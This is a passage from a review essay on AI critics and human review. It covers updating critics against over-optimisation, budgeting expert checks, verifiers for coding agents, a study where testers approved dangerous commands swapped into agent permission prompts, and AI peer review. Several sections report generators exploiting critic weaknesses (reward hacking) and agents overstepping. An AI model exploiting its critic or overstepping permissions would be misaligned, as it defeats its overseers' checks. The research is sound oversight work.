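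2. Ask the expert about a small sample of new outputs from time to time. Stop when the expert's score has clearly fallen.
3. Collect the expert's written feedback on the model's current outputs.
4. Use this feedback to update the critic, and continue training.

In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert. Each critic started as a copy of the model it would train. Training on the expert's own scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans.

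Ye and Benton updated the critic either by rewriting its prompt, mainly to add a grading guide based on the expert's feedback, or by fine-tuning it to reproduce the expert's written reasoning and scores. With fine-tuning, they updated the critic at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimisation. The table shows the share of the gap that each method closed and how many fewer expert judgments it used than direct training.

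| Critic | Stories | Experiment plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on smaller batches | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on larger batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with batches twice as large |

For experiment plans, updating the prompt did no better than leaving it alone. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable critic may benefit less from explicit instructions. For stories, early versions of the grading guide produced most of the improvement.

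The prompt-based method used most of its judgments for measurement. Each grading guide drew on only ten graded stories, but choosing the best of 20 candidate guides took 800 expert judgments, and each check for over-optimisation took another 100. A team that plans only for the examples its critic learns from would therefore run short of judgments.

Even the efficient methods need many judgments. The prompt-based run on stories used about 3,000, which implies about 150,000 for direct training and 7,500 for the fine-tuned version that needs the fewest. At 20 minutes each, 7,500 judgments would take a human expert 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Fine-tuning on a few examples at first made the story critic agree less with the expert, so using far fewer judgments might be worse than not training the critic at all.

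### What kind of feedback to collect

Written feedback was essential for stories. When Ye and Benton trained a critic on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgments as the larger fine-tuned version, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps of every update. Each update restored the critic's agreement with the expert, but only briefly.

A critic trained only on the expert's written comments closed about 80% of the gap, as much as one trained on both the comments and the scores. Leaving out the scores would help with human experts, who may find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves 71 or 74.

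But the score-only critic also output a number without first writing out its reasoning, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) suggests that this matters too. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a critic that reasoned in text was only modestly more accurate than a score-only critic on familiar problems, but its advantage grew as the problems became less familiar. On one competition set, its error was less than half that of the score-only critic. Ye and Benton's result therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the content of the feedback and how much from having the critic reason before it scored.

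Ye and Benton found that none of three ways of choosing outputs for feedback consistently produced a better critic than the others. They compared random outputs with two "informative" sets, those on which the critic's repeated scores varied most and those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Two prompts written from the same examples differed more in their results than the selection methods did on average. They tested this only for updating prompts, which can use five to ten examples. Thousands of well-chosen examples might still help fine-tuning. The result also doesn't conflict with the gains from labelling uncertain outputs to measure average quality, since measuring a critic and teaching it are different tasks.

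### Whether the updates themselves helped

The fine-tuned critics did well partly because of their large initial training set, so their success doesn't show that the later updates mattered. Ye and Benton tested whether the updates mattered for stories by restarting the generator and training it against critics from different rounds. All the critics agreed with the expert about equally well on the starting model's stories. After several hundred steps, the later critics agreed with the expert more than the first one did. The critics from the second and third rounds closed the full gap, but the first did not.

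Agreement on today's outputs is a poor guide to how reliable a critic will remain once training begins. The later critics had seen more judgments in total as well as fresher ones, so the test doesn't separate the effects of quantity and freshness. For experiment plans, further updates often didn't raise agreement much, and most of the benefit may have come from the initial training. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. Human experts may also be harder to imitate than a language model.

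*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) compares training and updating more directly. Qwen3-8B writes a draft, revises it after a critic comments, and then learns from the revisions that improved the draft. The critic receives a reward when its comment identifies a real weakness, Qwen3-8B follows the comment, and that aspect of the text improves. The table gives scores on a writing test.

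| Critic | Writer's score after training | Gain over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.33 | |
| Untrained, 120 billion parameters | 75.41 | 3.08 |
| Trained once, 8 billion parameters | 75.96 | 0.55 |
| Trained in three rounds alongside the writer | 76.72 | 0.76 |

The last two used the same total amounts of training data, so the 0.76 points come from spreading the training over three rounds. An untrained critic provided 70% of the total gain but was itself 15 times as large. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, a majority of three student raters preferred the writer trained with the updated critic on 36 prompts and the one trained with the static critic on 5. The differences in automated score may therefore understate what readers notice.

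The critics' training was specific to the generator they were trained to help. Critics trained for two other models raised Qwen3-8B's score by only 2.29 and 2.75 points, less than the large untrained critic did. A team that replaces its generator may therefore do better with a large untrained critic until it can retrain its specialised one.

### Critics that fall behind an agent

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied agents that act over many steps. After each attempt at a task, a critic offers one or two suggestions and the agent tries again. The critic's reward depends on how much the second attempt improves. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B with no critic, with a critic frozen throughout training, and with a critic that learned alongside the agent.

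| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Searching for answers | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

On science experiments, the frozen critic lowered the agent's score by more than ten points, and that of a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, by nine. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent relied too heavily on advice that no longer fitted its mistakes. In the shopping task, broad advice fell from 62% of the updated critic's suggestions early in training to 9% late in training, while suggestions that identified precise errors rose from 13% to 42%.

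The frozen critic apparently had no training on these tasks, so the comparison mixes the benefit of training a critic with the benefit of keeping it updated. It still shows that an unsuitable critic can be worse than no critic. Training the critic alongside the agent took 11% to 25% longer than training the agent alone.

Written grading criteria can also become outdated. As *RARE* (2026) trained a model to write scripts, more and more of the original criteria gave full marks to all eight scripts in a group, so those criteria could no longer distinguish better scripts from worse ones. To measure the effect of a single update, it continued training from the same checkpoint with either the old or the revised criteria. The revised criteria produced scores 0.12 points higher after five steps and 0.79 points higher after 20.

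Changing the criteria makes progress harder to measure. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a rising score may then reflect a different standard instead of better work. Chen, Yan and colleagues avoid this in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) by keeping two sets of measures. Their system revises the criteria used to diagnose an agent's failures, and suspends a criterion when the failures it detects have stopped appearing. But it accepts a change to the agent's tools or instructions only if performance improves on separate tasks with a fixed measure of success.

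### Updating a critic without new expert labels

Li and colleagues needed no human labels because each simulated environment scored the agent's attempts. For mathematics, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, used a program that compares final answers. It misses many correct solutions because of their format, with a recall of only 63%, but 96% of the solutions it accepts are correct. Hong and colleagues used accepted solutions as good examples and had another model turn them into wrong ones. They then updated the critic on these pairs at every training step, to stop the generator from exploiting the weaknesses of a fixed critic.

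In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic using proofs that experts had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. A critic trained only to match these scores could give a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that don't exist. They therefore trained a second critic, also on expert judgments, to check whether the reported flaws were real. Using the second critic in training raised the average quality of the first critic's reports, as rated by the second critic, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the first critic's scores less accurate. Because the second critic was used for both training and rating, the improvement may partly reflect the first critic learning to satisfy it.

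As the proofs got harder to judge, the two critics took over the labelling. The system ran the first critic many times on each proof and used the second to check any flaws it reported. It accepted a low score if the second critic confirmed enough of these reports and a perfect score if it confirmed none. It discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human labelling, and Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Human experts also graded the final model's best proofs and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

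Automatic labels work here because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. But they can't correct a mistake that both critics make. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a critic and generator trained together, without outside evidence, may learn the same shortcuts. A system that labels its own data therefore still needs people to check its labels occasionally.

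### When training and fresh labels are worth the cost

Suppose a general critic is already in place. Training a specialised one is worthwhile if

*N* × *p* × Δ*r* × *L* > *C*

where *N* is the number of outputs that the new critic will check before it becomes outdated, *p* is the share of bad outputs, Δ*r* is the gain in recall, *L* is the loss from a missed error and *C* is the cost of labels and training. This assumes that the two critics raise equally many false alarms.

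For example, 7,500 judgments at $20 each cost $150,000. If 1% of outputs are bad, a missed error costs $500, and training on these judgments raises recall by ten percentage points, the specialised critic saves $0.50 per output. It must check 300,000 outputs to pay for its labels. A team that expects to change its generator after 100,000 outputs should keep the general critic. A specialised critic may still be worth training if it is much cheaper to run, as Kim and colleagues' small critic would be.

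The break-even point for an update needs to be calculated separately. If 1,500 new judgments cost $30,000 and restore five points of lost recall, the update pays for itself after 120,000 outputs. Updates are most valuable when the critic's scores are used to train the generator, because training then pushes outputs toward errors the critic misses. If the generator stays the same, the critic may work well for a long time. In that case, a new model, a new kind of task or a change in what customers want is a better reason to buy labels than a fixed schedule.

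The hard part is noticing that recall has fallen. If 1% of outputs are bad, finding 100 bad ones in a random sample takes about 10,000 labels, or $200,000 at the same price. Planting 100 errors at $100 each would cost $10,000, and a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight points. But CriticGPT was weak on types of bug that contractors rarely planted, which suggests that such tests can miss natural errors. The planted errors should therefore resemble recent failures that people found by other means.

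## Experiments on where a limited number of checks should go

The marginal rule puts each hour of checking where it prevents the most loss, but a team has to predict where that is. Several experiments fix the number of checks and vary how cases are chosen. The main experiments on human review used fixed repair rules or previously recorded human opinions in place of live reviewers, so their results concern the choice of cases, not how well people review under pressure.

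### Ranking wrong answers by whether someone can fix them

*Risk Is Not Review Value* tests review queues on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Half are correct and half contain a planted error. The proposed score for each answer is

risk × fixability × impact / cost

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. Fixability, from 0 to 1, reflects how clearly the evidence points to a single correction, and impact runs from 1 to 3. The main test assigns every review the same cost. A wrong number has a fixability of 1 and an impact of 1, while a conclusion that contradicts the evidence has a fixability of 0.2 and an impact of 3. A wrong number with a 60% risk therefore scores 0.60 (0.6 × 1 × 1) and ranks above a wrong conclusion with a 90% risk, which scores 0.54 (0.9 × 0.2 × 3). The baseline ranks answers by risk alone.

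The simulated reviewer repairs a wrong answer only if the source data determine the correction. The two measures are the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews and the share that remain wrong after the repairs. A budget of 144 reviews covers 20% of the answers, so at least 60% of the 360 wrong answers must go unreviewed.

| Ranking rule | Wrong answers not reviewed | Wrong answers not repaired |
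| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Self-confidence | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Risk alone | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Risk, fixability and impact | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Best possible | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Ranking by risk alone finds nearly as many wrong answers as possible, but only 43 of them are repairable, compared with 102 under the full score. Ranking by self-confidence finds about half as many wrong answers as ranking by risk but leads to more repairs (64). The full score also leaves fewer wrong answers unrepaired at budgets of 5%, 10% and 40%.

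The gap at 20% is far too large to be due to chance, but it depends on the test's assumptions. The type of error largely determines both an answer's fixability score and whether the simulated reviewer can repair the answer, so the test's design favours the full score. Raising each of the two components of fixability by 0.2 removes the advantage, because wrong conclusions and unsupported additions then rank above wrong numbers.

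The second measure also doesn't count errors stopped by withholding an answer that nobody can repair. If reviewers can withhold such answers, the two rules stop almost the same number of errors, and risk alone is better at stopping serious ones. Weighted by impact, risk alone leaves 55% of the errors unreviewed, compared with 67% for the full score. Fixability should therefore count for much less in a pipeline where reviewers can block bad outputs.

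### Reviews that would change a decision

An expert's opinion can improve a prediction without changing what anyone does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, propose ranking cases by boundary regret, which is the expected loss from keeping the model's decision after hearing the expert:

boundary regret = best expected reward given the expert's answer − expected reward of the model's original decision given that answer

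Before the review, the system averages this over the expert's possible answers. Shah and colleagues prove that the average equals the value of consulting the expert if the probabilities are right.

Suppose a model puts the chance of a disease at 30%. A radiologist would report the disease in a third of such cases, which would raise the chance to 70%. Otherwise it would fall to 10%. The value of the reading depends on the rewards:

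- If treating a sick patient and leaving a healthy one alone are each worth 1, treatment makes sense above 50%. Only a positive reading changes the decision, and the review is worth 0.13 on average.
- If treating a sick patient is worth 5, the threshold falls to 17%. Only a negative reading changes the decision, and the review is worth 0.27.
- If leaving a healthy patient alone is worth 5 and treating a sick one is worth 1, the threshold rises to 83%. Neither reading changes the decision, so the review is worth nothing.

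Shah and colleagues tested the rule on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had already read for five conditions. For each radiologist, they took the majority vote of the other four as the correct answer. When a rule selected an image, the system revealed the radiologist's recorded reading and combined it with the model's estimate to make a new decision. The table shows the reward gained per 100 images, compared with no review, when the rule could select 20% of them.

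| Ranking rule | Equal rewards | Finding disease worth 5 times as much | Clearing healthy patients worth 5 times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary regret | 16.4 | 19.1 | 0.3 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 14.4 | 18.9 | 0.3 |
| Model's uncertainty | 14.4 | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| How much the reader improves the prediction | 9.2 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
| Learned deferral rule | 7.0 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
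| Random | 7.6 | 10.9 | 0.1 |

With equal rewards, the threshold is 50%, so closeness to the threshold and uncertainty give the same ranking. Boundary regret beat them in 22 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition and lost in one. It led by 0.6 points at a budget of 5% and by 5.3 points at 50%. When finding disease was worth more, uncertainty fell behind because it still ranked images near 50% highest. Closeness to the threshold did almost as well as boundary regret, and slightly better at a budget of 50%.

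In the last column, few images were near the 83% threshold, so boundary regret had no advantage and hardly any review was worthwhile. On average, 97% of the images where the model and radiologist disagreed most had an estimated boundary regret of zero.

The 25 combinations share the same images, so they are weaker evidence than 25 separate experiments. A larger analysis used six versions of the classifier and eight radiologists. At a 20% budget, the ranking's lead over ranking by closeness to the threshold fell to 0.9 points with equal rewards and rose to 3.1 when finding disease was worth more. The ranking seems useful, but its advantage varies with the classifier. Replacing the learned deferral rule with a small decision tree raised its gain from 7.0 to 15.2, so a simpler method may be nearly as good.

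The classifier made many errors that review could correct. With equal rewards, reviewing a random half of the images raised accuracy by 20 points, so about 40 of every 100 reviews corrected a wrong decision, net of any new mistakes. A pipeline with fewer errors has less to gain from any ranking.

Using the wrong rewards reduced the gain more than using a simpler score did. When finding disease was worth five times as much but the system chose images as if the rewards were equal, the gain at a 20% budget fell from 19.1 to about 12.5, not far above random selection. The two sets of selected images did not overlap. A team should therefore agree on how serious each type of error is relative to the others before refining its ranking score.

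### Choosing which parts of a case to review

Human reviewers with limited time can also check only some parts of every case. As described earlier, Tan and colleagues found that human judgments on three of ten aspects of a conference paper were nearly as useful as judgments on all ten for predicting the paper's average reviewer score. On a ten-point scale, the mean absolute error of the predictions was about 0.70 with GPT-5-mini's aspect scores alone and 0.48 with all ten human judgments.

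Choosing two or three aspects at random gave an error 0.08 to 0.17 points larger than Tan and colleagues' rule did. That difference is substantial, since the largest possible gain is about 0.22. Ranking aspects only by how strongly they predict the outcome, ignoring the information the AI already has, was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons.

However, the successful rule chose the same aspects for every paper. When it had three to choose, it picked support for the claims, originality and significance. A version that could choose different aspects for each paper had an error 0.010 to 0.028 points larger. For this task, a fixed checklist works as well as a routing system and is much easier to run.

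The human judgments and the target scores came from the same past reviews, so Tan and colleagues also used one reviewer's judgments to predict the other reviewers' average score. Adding human judgments on three aspects still closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using only the AI's judgments and adding all ten human ones, compared with 94% to 98% in the original test.

The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. A rule that learns from past variation will tend to skip rare problems, however serious they are. Tan and colleagues recommend always asking a person about rare but serious problems, which adds one question per paper. They make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read the paper whether there are three questions or ten.

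### How useful uncertainty is

Uncertainty is a reasonable starting point for choosing what to check when all errors are about equally serious, but a poor one otherwise. In the X-ray test, ranking by uncertainty achieved 77% of boundary regret's advantage over random selection when rewards were equal, and 48% when finding disease was worth more. The weak result for self-confidence in *Risk Is Not Review Value* matters less because researchers planted the errors in that test, while people using a model would need to find the model's own mistakes.

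Disagreement between models can be a better signal of where errors are. In *EviSearch* (2026), a system for extracting data from clinical trial reports, a review queue based on disagreement between agents contained 15.6% of the table cells and 40% of the errors. Reviewing that queue raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of random cells raised it to 93.0%. The random-review figure matches what would be expected if the reviewer corrected every error, so real gains would probably be smaller.

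This is consistent with the poor results Tan and colleagues got from choosing aspects by expected disagreement. When two agents extract conflicting values for the same cell, at least one is wrong, whereas a gap between AI and human scores may be only a constant offset. Disagreement is therefore most useful for factual outputs. Even there, 60% of the errors in *EviSearch* were outside the queue, so reviewers would need another way to find them.

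### Timing checks on a coding agent

Automated checks cost less than human ones, but an agent that takes dozens of steps can still spend more on checking than on its work. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) varied which steps to check on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. At each checked step, the agent's model, MiniMax-M2.7, proposed five actions, and a second call to the same model chose one before the agent acted. Another model labelled the phase of the work. The baseline had no such checks.

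| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks resolved | Cost relative to baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Finishing up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking only the final phase resolved the most tasks and used the fewest checks. But it beat checking every fifth step by 1.6 percentage points, or eight tasks, and each arrangement with checks had only one run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same benchmark. The best and worst runs of an identical setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

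The baseline's three runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the other arrangements vary as much, two equally good ones would score at least 1.6 points apart about 40% of the time. The final phase was also the best of several that Zou and colleagues tried, which makes a lucky result more likely. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.6 points would require about 12 runs of each arrangement.

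The table therefore doesn't establish that late checks are better than regular ones. It gives stronger evidence against checking every step, which more than doubled the cost for a gain of half a point. The stated costs leave out the model that labels the phases, so checking one phase saves somewhat less than they suggest.

### A small critic that decides when to check

Zou and colleagues also tried a much smaller critic, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. With this critic, which had no special training, the system resolved 76.0% of tasks while checking 89% of steps, with three candidate actions at each. This cost 1.28 times the baseline, excluding the cost of running the critic. Using the large model as critic with three candidates resolved only slightly more tasks, 76.2%, but cost 2.16 times the baseline.

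They then trained the small critic on 30,000 actions that a stronger model had scored. The trained critic rates the agent's proposed action and requests alternatives only if the rating is below a threshold. The table shows averages over repeated runs with two agents.

| | MiniMax-M2.7: resolved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: resolved | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
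| Untrained critic chooses when to check | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
| Trained critic chooses when to check | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

The trained critic checked fewer than 4% of steps and gained 1.7 points over no checks for each agent. If each average comes from three runs, these gains are about 1.8 and 2.5 standard errors. Neither result is conclusive alone, but together they make a real benefit likely. The DeepSeek result is the cleaner test because Zou and colleagues chose the thresholds for MiniMax using some of the same tasks.

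Training the critic added a further 0.3 and 0.7 points, which is within the noise. It more clearly reduced the number of checks and the total cost. This suggests trying an untrained small critic first and training one only if the pipeline is large enough for the savings to matter.

Checks can also make an agent perform worse. When Zou and colleagues told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked for varied ones, it resolved 70.2% of tasks, 5.3 points below the baseline. Chance would not easily explain a drop that large. The agent switched from exploring the code to fixing it at different points than usual, and they suspect that having to invent alternatives disrupted its work.

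### Who checks, and how many times

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compares 17 ways of checking a coding agent's work, using seven models. It tests each design on about 30 tasks per benchmark, with three attempts per task, and compares the results with those of the same agent without the added checks. The table shows the range of average gains in percentage points.

| Kind of check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
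| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 |
| The agent rechecks its own work before finishing | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 |
| A separate critic reviews the finished work | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 |

A separate critic added 13% to 25% to the cost on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on SWE-bench. Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish and making it continue added 60% to 76% on Terminal-Bench and 48% to 56% on SWE-bench. Both kinds of check come near the end, so this comparison favours changing who does the check over changing when the check happens.

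The evidence on timing is mixed. Reminders right after an edit and reminders a few turns later had average effects within half a point of each other. Asking the agent to recheck its work earlier, while it still had time for repairs, improved the gain in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.4 points. This result is promising but not firmly established, because each design had only about 600 attempts per benchmark, and run-to-run variation alone gives the difference between two designs a standard error of up to 3 points.

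Most of the gains from a separate critic on Terminal-Bench are large enough to distinguish from this noise. On SWE-bench, the gains depend heavily on one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained 14 to 21 points. The other six models gained 2 to 5 points on average, depending on the design.

More rounds of review bring diminishing returns, as an earlier section described. Even the second round added only 2.9 points on average, which is about the size of the standard error, and the effect varied by model. The second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%, so a team should test a second round on its own agent before adopting it.

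Using two critics at once reached 64.4% at $0.60 per attempt, 1.2 points below two rounds at almost the same cost, so this experiment doesn't show which is better. Using four critics at once instead of four rounds saved money mainly because the agent cost $0.48 per attempt instead of $0.63. Critic time cost about $0.14 either way.

Automated tests graded the coding tasks, but people judged another 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game. They compared results produced with and without a check, without knowing which was which. They preferred the results with a separate critic 13 to 24 percentage points more often than the results without a check, but preferred the results with initial instructions or with reminders slightly less often than those without. These people judged only the finished work and weren't reviewers in the pipeline.

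### Spending the budget on a better first attempt

The budget for checks could instead be used to let the model work longer before any check. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) included this alternative in an experiment with Qwen3-4B on 500 mathematics problems. A check meant asking the same model to test its answer and change it if the tests failed.

| Method | Correct answers | Right answers made wrong | Tokens per problem |
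| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short attempt, no check | 59.0% | 0% | 4,313 |
| Short attempt, always check | 75.5% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| Short attempt, check 48% of answers | 76.3% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| Longer attempt, no check | 76.0% | 0% | 5,124 |

Selective checking changed significantly fewer right answers to wrong ones than checking everything did, although the difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But a longer first attempt was about as accurate as selective checking and used 28% fewer tokens. Many short attempts had failed only because the model ran out of space.

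The same pattern appeared on a set of 1,319 easier problems. Only 38 short attempts ran out of space, and checking them raised their accuracy from 16% to 53%, but checking the completed attempts lowered their accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. A simple rule based on signs such as whether an attempt had run out of space chose what to check almost as well as a trained model did.

On common-sense questions, checking every answer reduced accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. Dip and colleagues therefore recommend setting the length of the first attempt before adding checks, and counting repaired and spoiled answers separately. The tests used one small model that checked its own work, so a separate or stronger critic might do better. Even so, a team that compares its critic only with an agent stopped too early may credit the critic with repairs that a longer attempt would have made unnecessary.

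## Trials comparing human, automated and mixed review

Several large studies have compared live reviewers with automated critics, or with teams of both.

### One dangerous command among the permission prompts

In the study of 1,053 paid testers mentioned earlier, Anthropic compared auto mode's critic with people answering a coding agent's permission requests. A research vendor recruited the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the prompt's text had changed.

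The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands. Auto mode's critic stopped 89% of the same commands, although the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that it still let 11% through. With this many testers, each figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the critic's rate stayed flat.

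Anthropic calls this habituation "approval fatigue", meaning that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If hasty testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, their haste would account for some of the difference. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue isn't the main problem.

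Whether people expect a threat seems to matter more. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. They caught two thirds of the threats and 88% of the obviously destructive commands, about the same share as auto mode's critic caught in Anthropic's study. The two studies used different commands, and people who choose to play such a game may know more than most about security. Still, the result suggests that many of Anthropic's testers could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it. Vigilance also caused false alarms, and only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

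The artificial setting could have biased Anthropic's result in either direction. The testers had no code or passwords of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, and real users may go weeks without seeing a dangerous command, so real users could be even less alert.

The study also measured only recall. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, and a critic that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the separate test described earlier, auto mode's critic blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. It also caught a smaller share, 83%, of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the study's 89% may be too high for less clear-cut dangers.

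Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, where it also reported that business customers using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. A somewhat more favorable choice of commands would not reverse a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but the exact figures need independent replication.

The study supports letting a critic take over routine approvals, but it provides little evidence about how well a fresh expert reviews one important plan a day. Such a reviewer knows that the case matters, has time to examine it and understands the project. The 17% figure doesn't apply here, because even early in a session the testers were answering routine prompts in the middle of other work. A team could measure how well its experts review by planting mistakes in a few of the plans they receive.

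### AI and human reviews of scientific papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were those the journals had originally received. The AI reviews came from three agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents read each manuscript as it stood before review, and they could open its supplementary files and code and search the web. Each agent could make at most five criticisms per paper.

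Kim and colleagues split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Scientists with matching expertise judged each one in three steps:

1. Is the criticism correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, how significant is it, on a scale from 0 to 2?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, has the highest significance and comes with enough evidence. The scientists also chose each paper's best and worst human reviewers. The table gives averages across papers.

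| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more significant. All three had a higher share of fully positive criticisms than the worst human, but only GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher share than the best human.

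These percentages measure something like precision, but not recall, because nobody has a complete list of each paper's flaws. The limit of five criticisms probably raised the AI reviewers' percentages, since a reviewer who can make only a few points will tend to pick the strongest. Human reviewers averaged 8.8 criticisms and AI reviewers 4.2. The best human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings in total, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2.

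The AI reviewers had their clearest lead on significance, which was also the hardest quality to judge. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its level of significance only 60% of the time.

The scientists' comments help explain the scores. The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods, and for reading the submitted code. One scientist wrote that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long. The most common complaint was that AI reviewers lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep internal. AI reviewers also wrongly listed things as missing when they were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for not correcting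 a known bias, although the paper describes the correction in an equation and several lines of text.

This division of strengths suggests having automated critics do the laborious checks and people judge whether a criticism matters in context. People who filter AI criticisms need to know the field, because many of the bad ones would be reasonable in a different context.

### Replacing some of the reviewers on a panel

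An AI reviewer raised 27% of the points a given human reviewer made, and another human raised 26%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer made, and 82% of those were correct. But when Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different reviewers of the same paper, 21% of AI–AI pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% of human–human pairs.

They then combined the existing reviews into panels of three for 53 papers. The last column counts fully positive criticisms that no other panel member raised.

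| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Not fully positive | Fully positive and unique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three people | 25.8 | 14.6 | 3.9 |
| Two people and one AI | 21.4 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| One person and two AIs | 17.1 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

Replacing one of the three human reviewers with an AI did not change the number of unique, fully positive criticisms, and it left authors with about a fifth fewer weak criticisms to read. Replacing all three reviewers cut the number of unique contributions by more than half.

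The last column understates the all-AI panel's performance because it excludes any serious flaw that two reviewers both find. Counting each shared flaw once would narrow the gap. The three people would probably still score higher, since they made 11.2 fully positive criticisms per paper to the AIs' 7.5 and repeated one another less. The results may not hold if people review less carefully when they know that an AI is on the panel.

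Using GPT-5.4 as a critic to filter out criticisms that it rated less than fully positive left the panel of two people and one AI with 59% fewer weak criticisms, but also 44% fewer unique, fully positive ones.

### Mammography: letting a risk score decide how many people look

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomised trial in Sweden tested whether a model's risk score could decide which ones need both. It is a large test of triage, meaning that the critic sets how much human attention each case gets. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure for the AI group:

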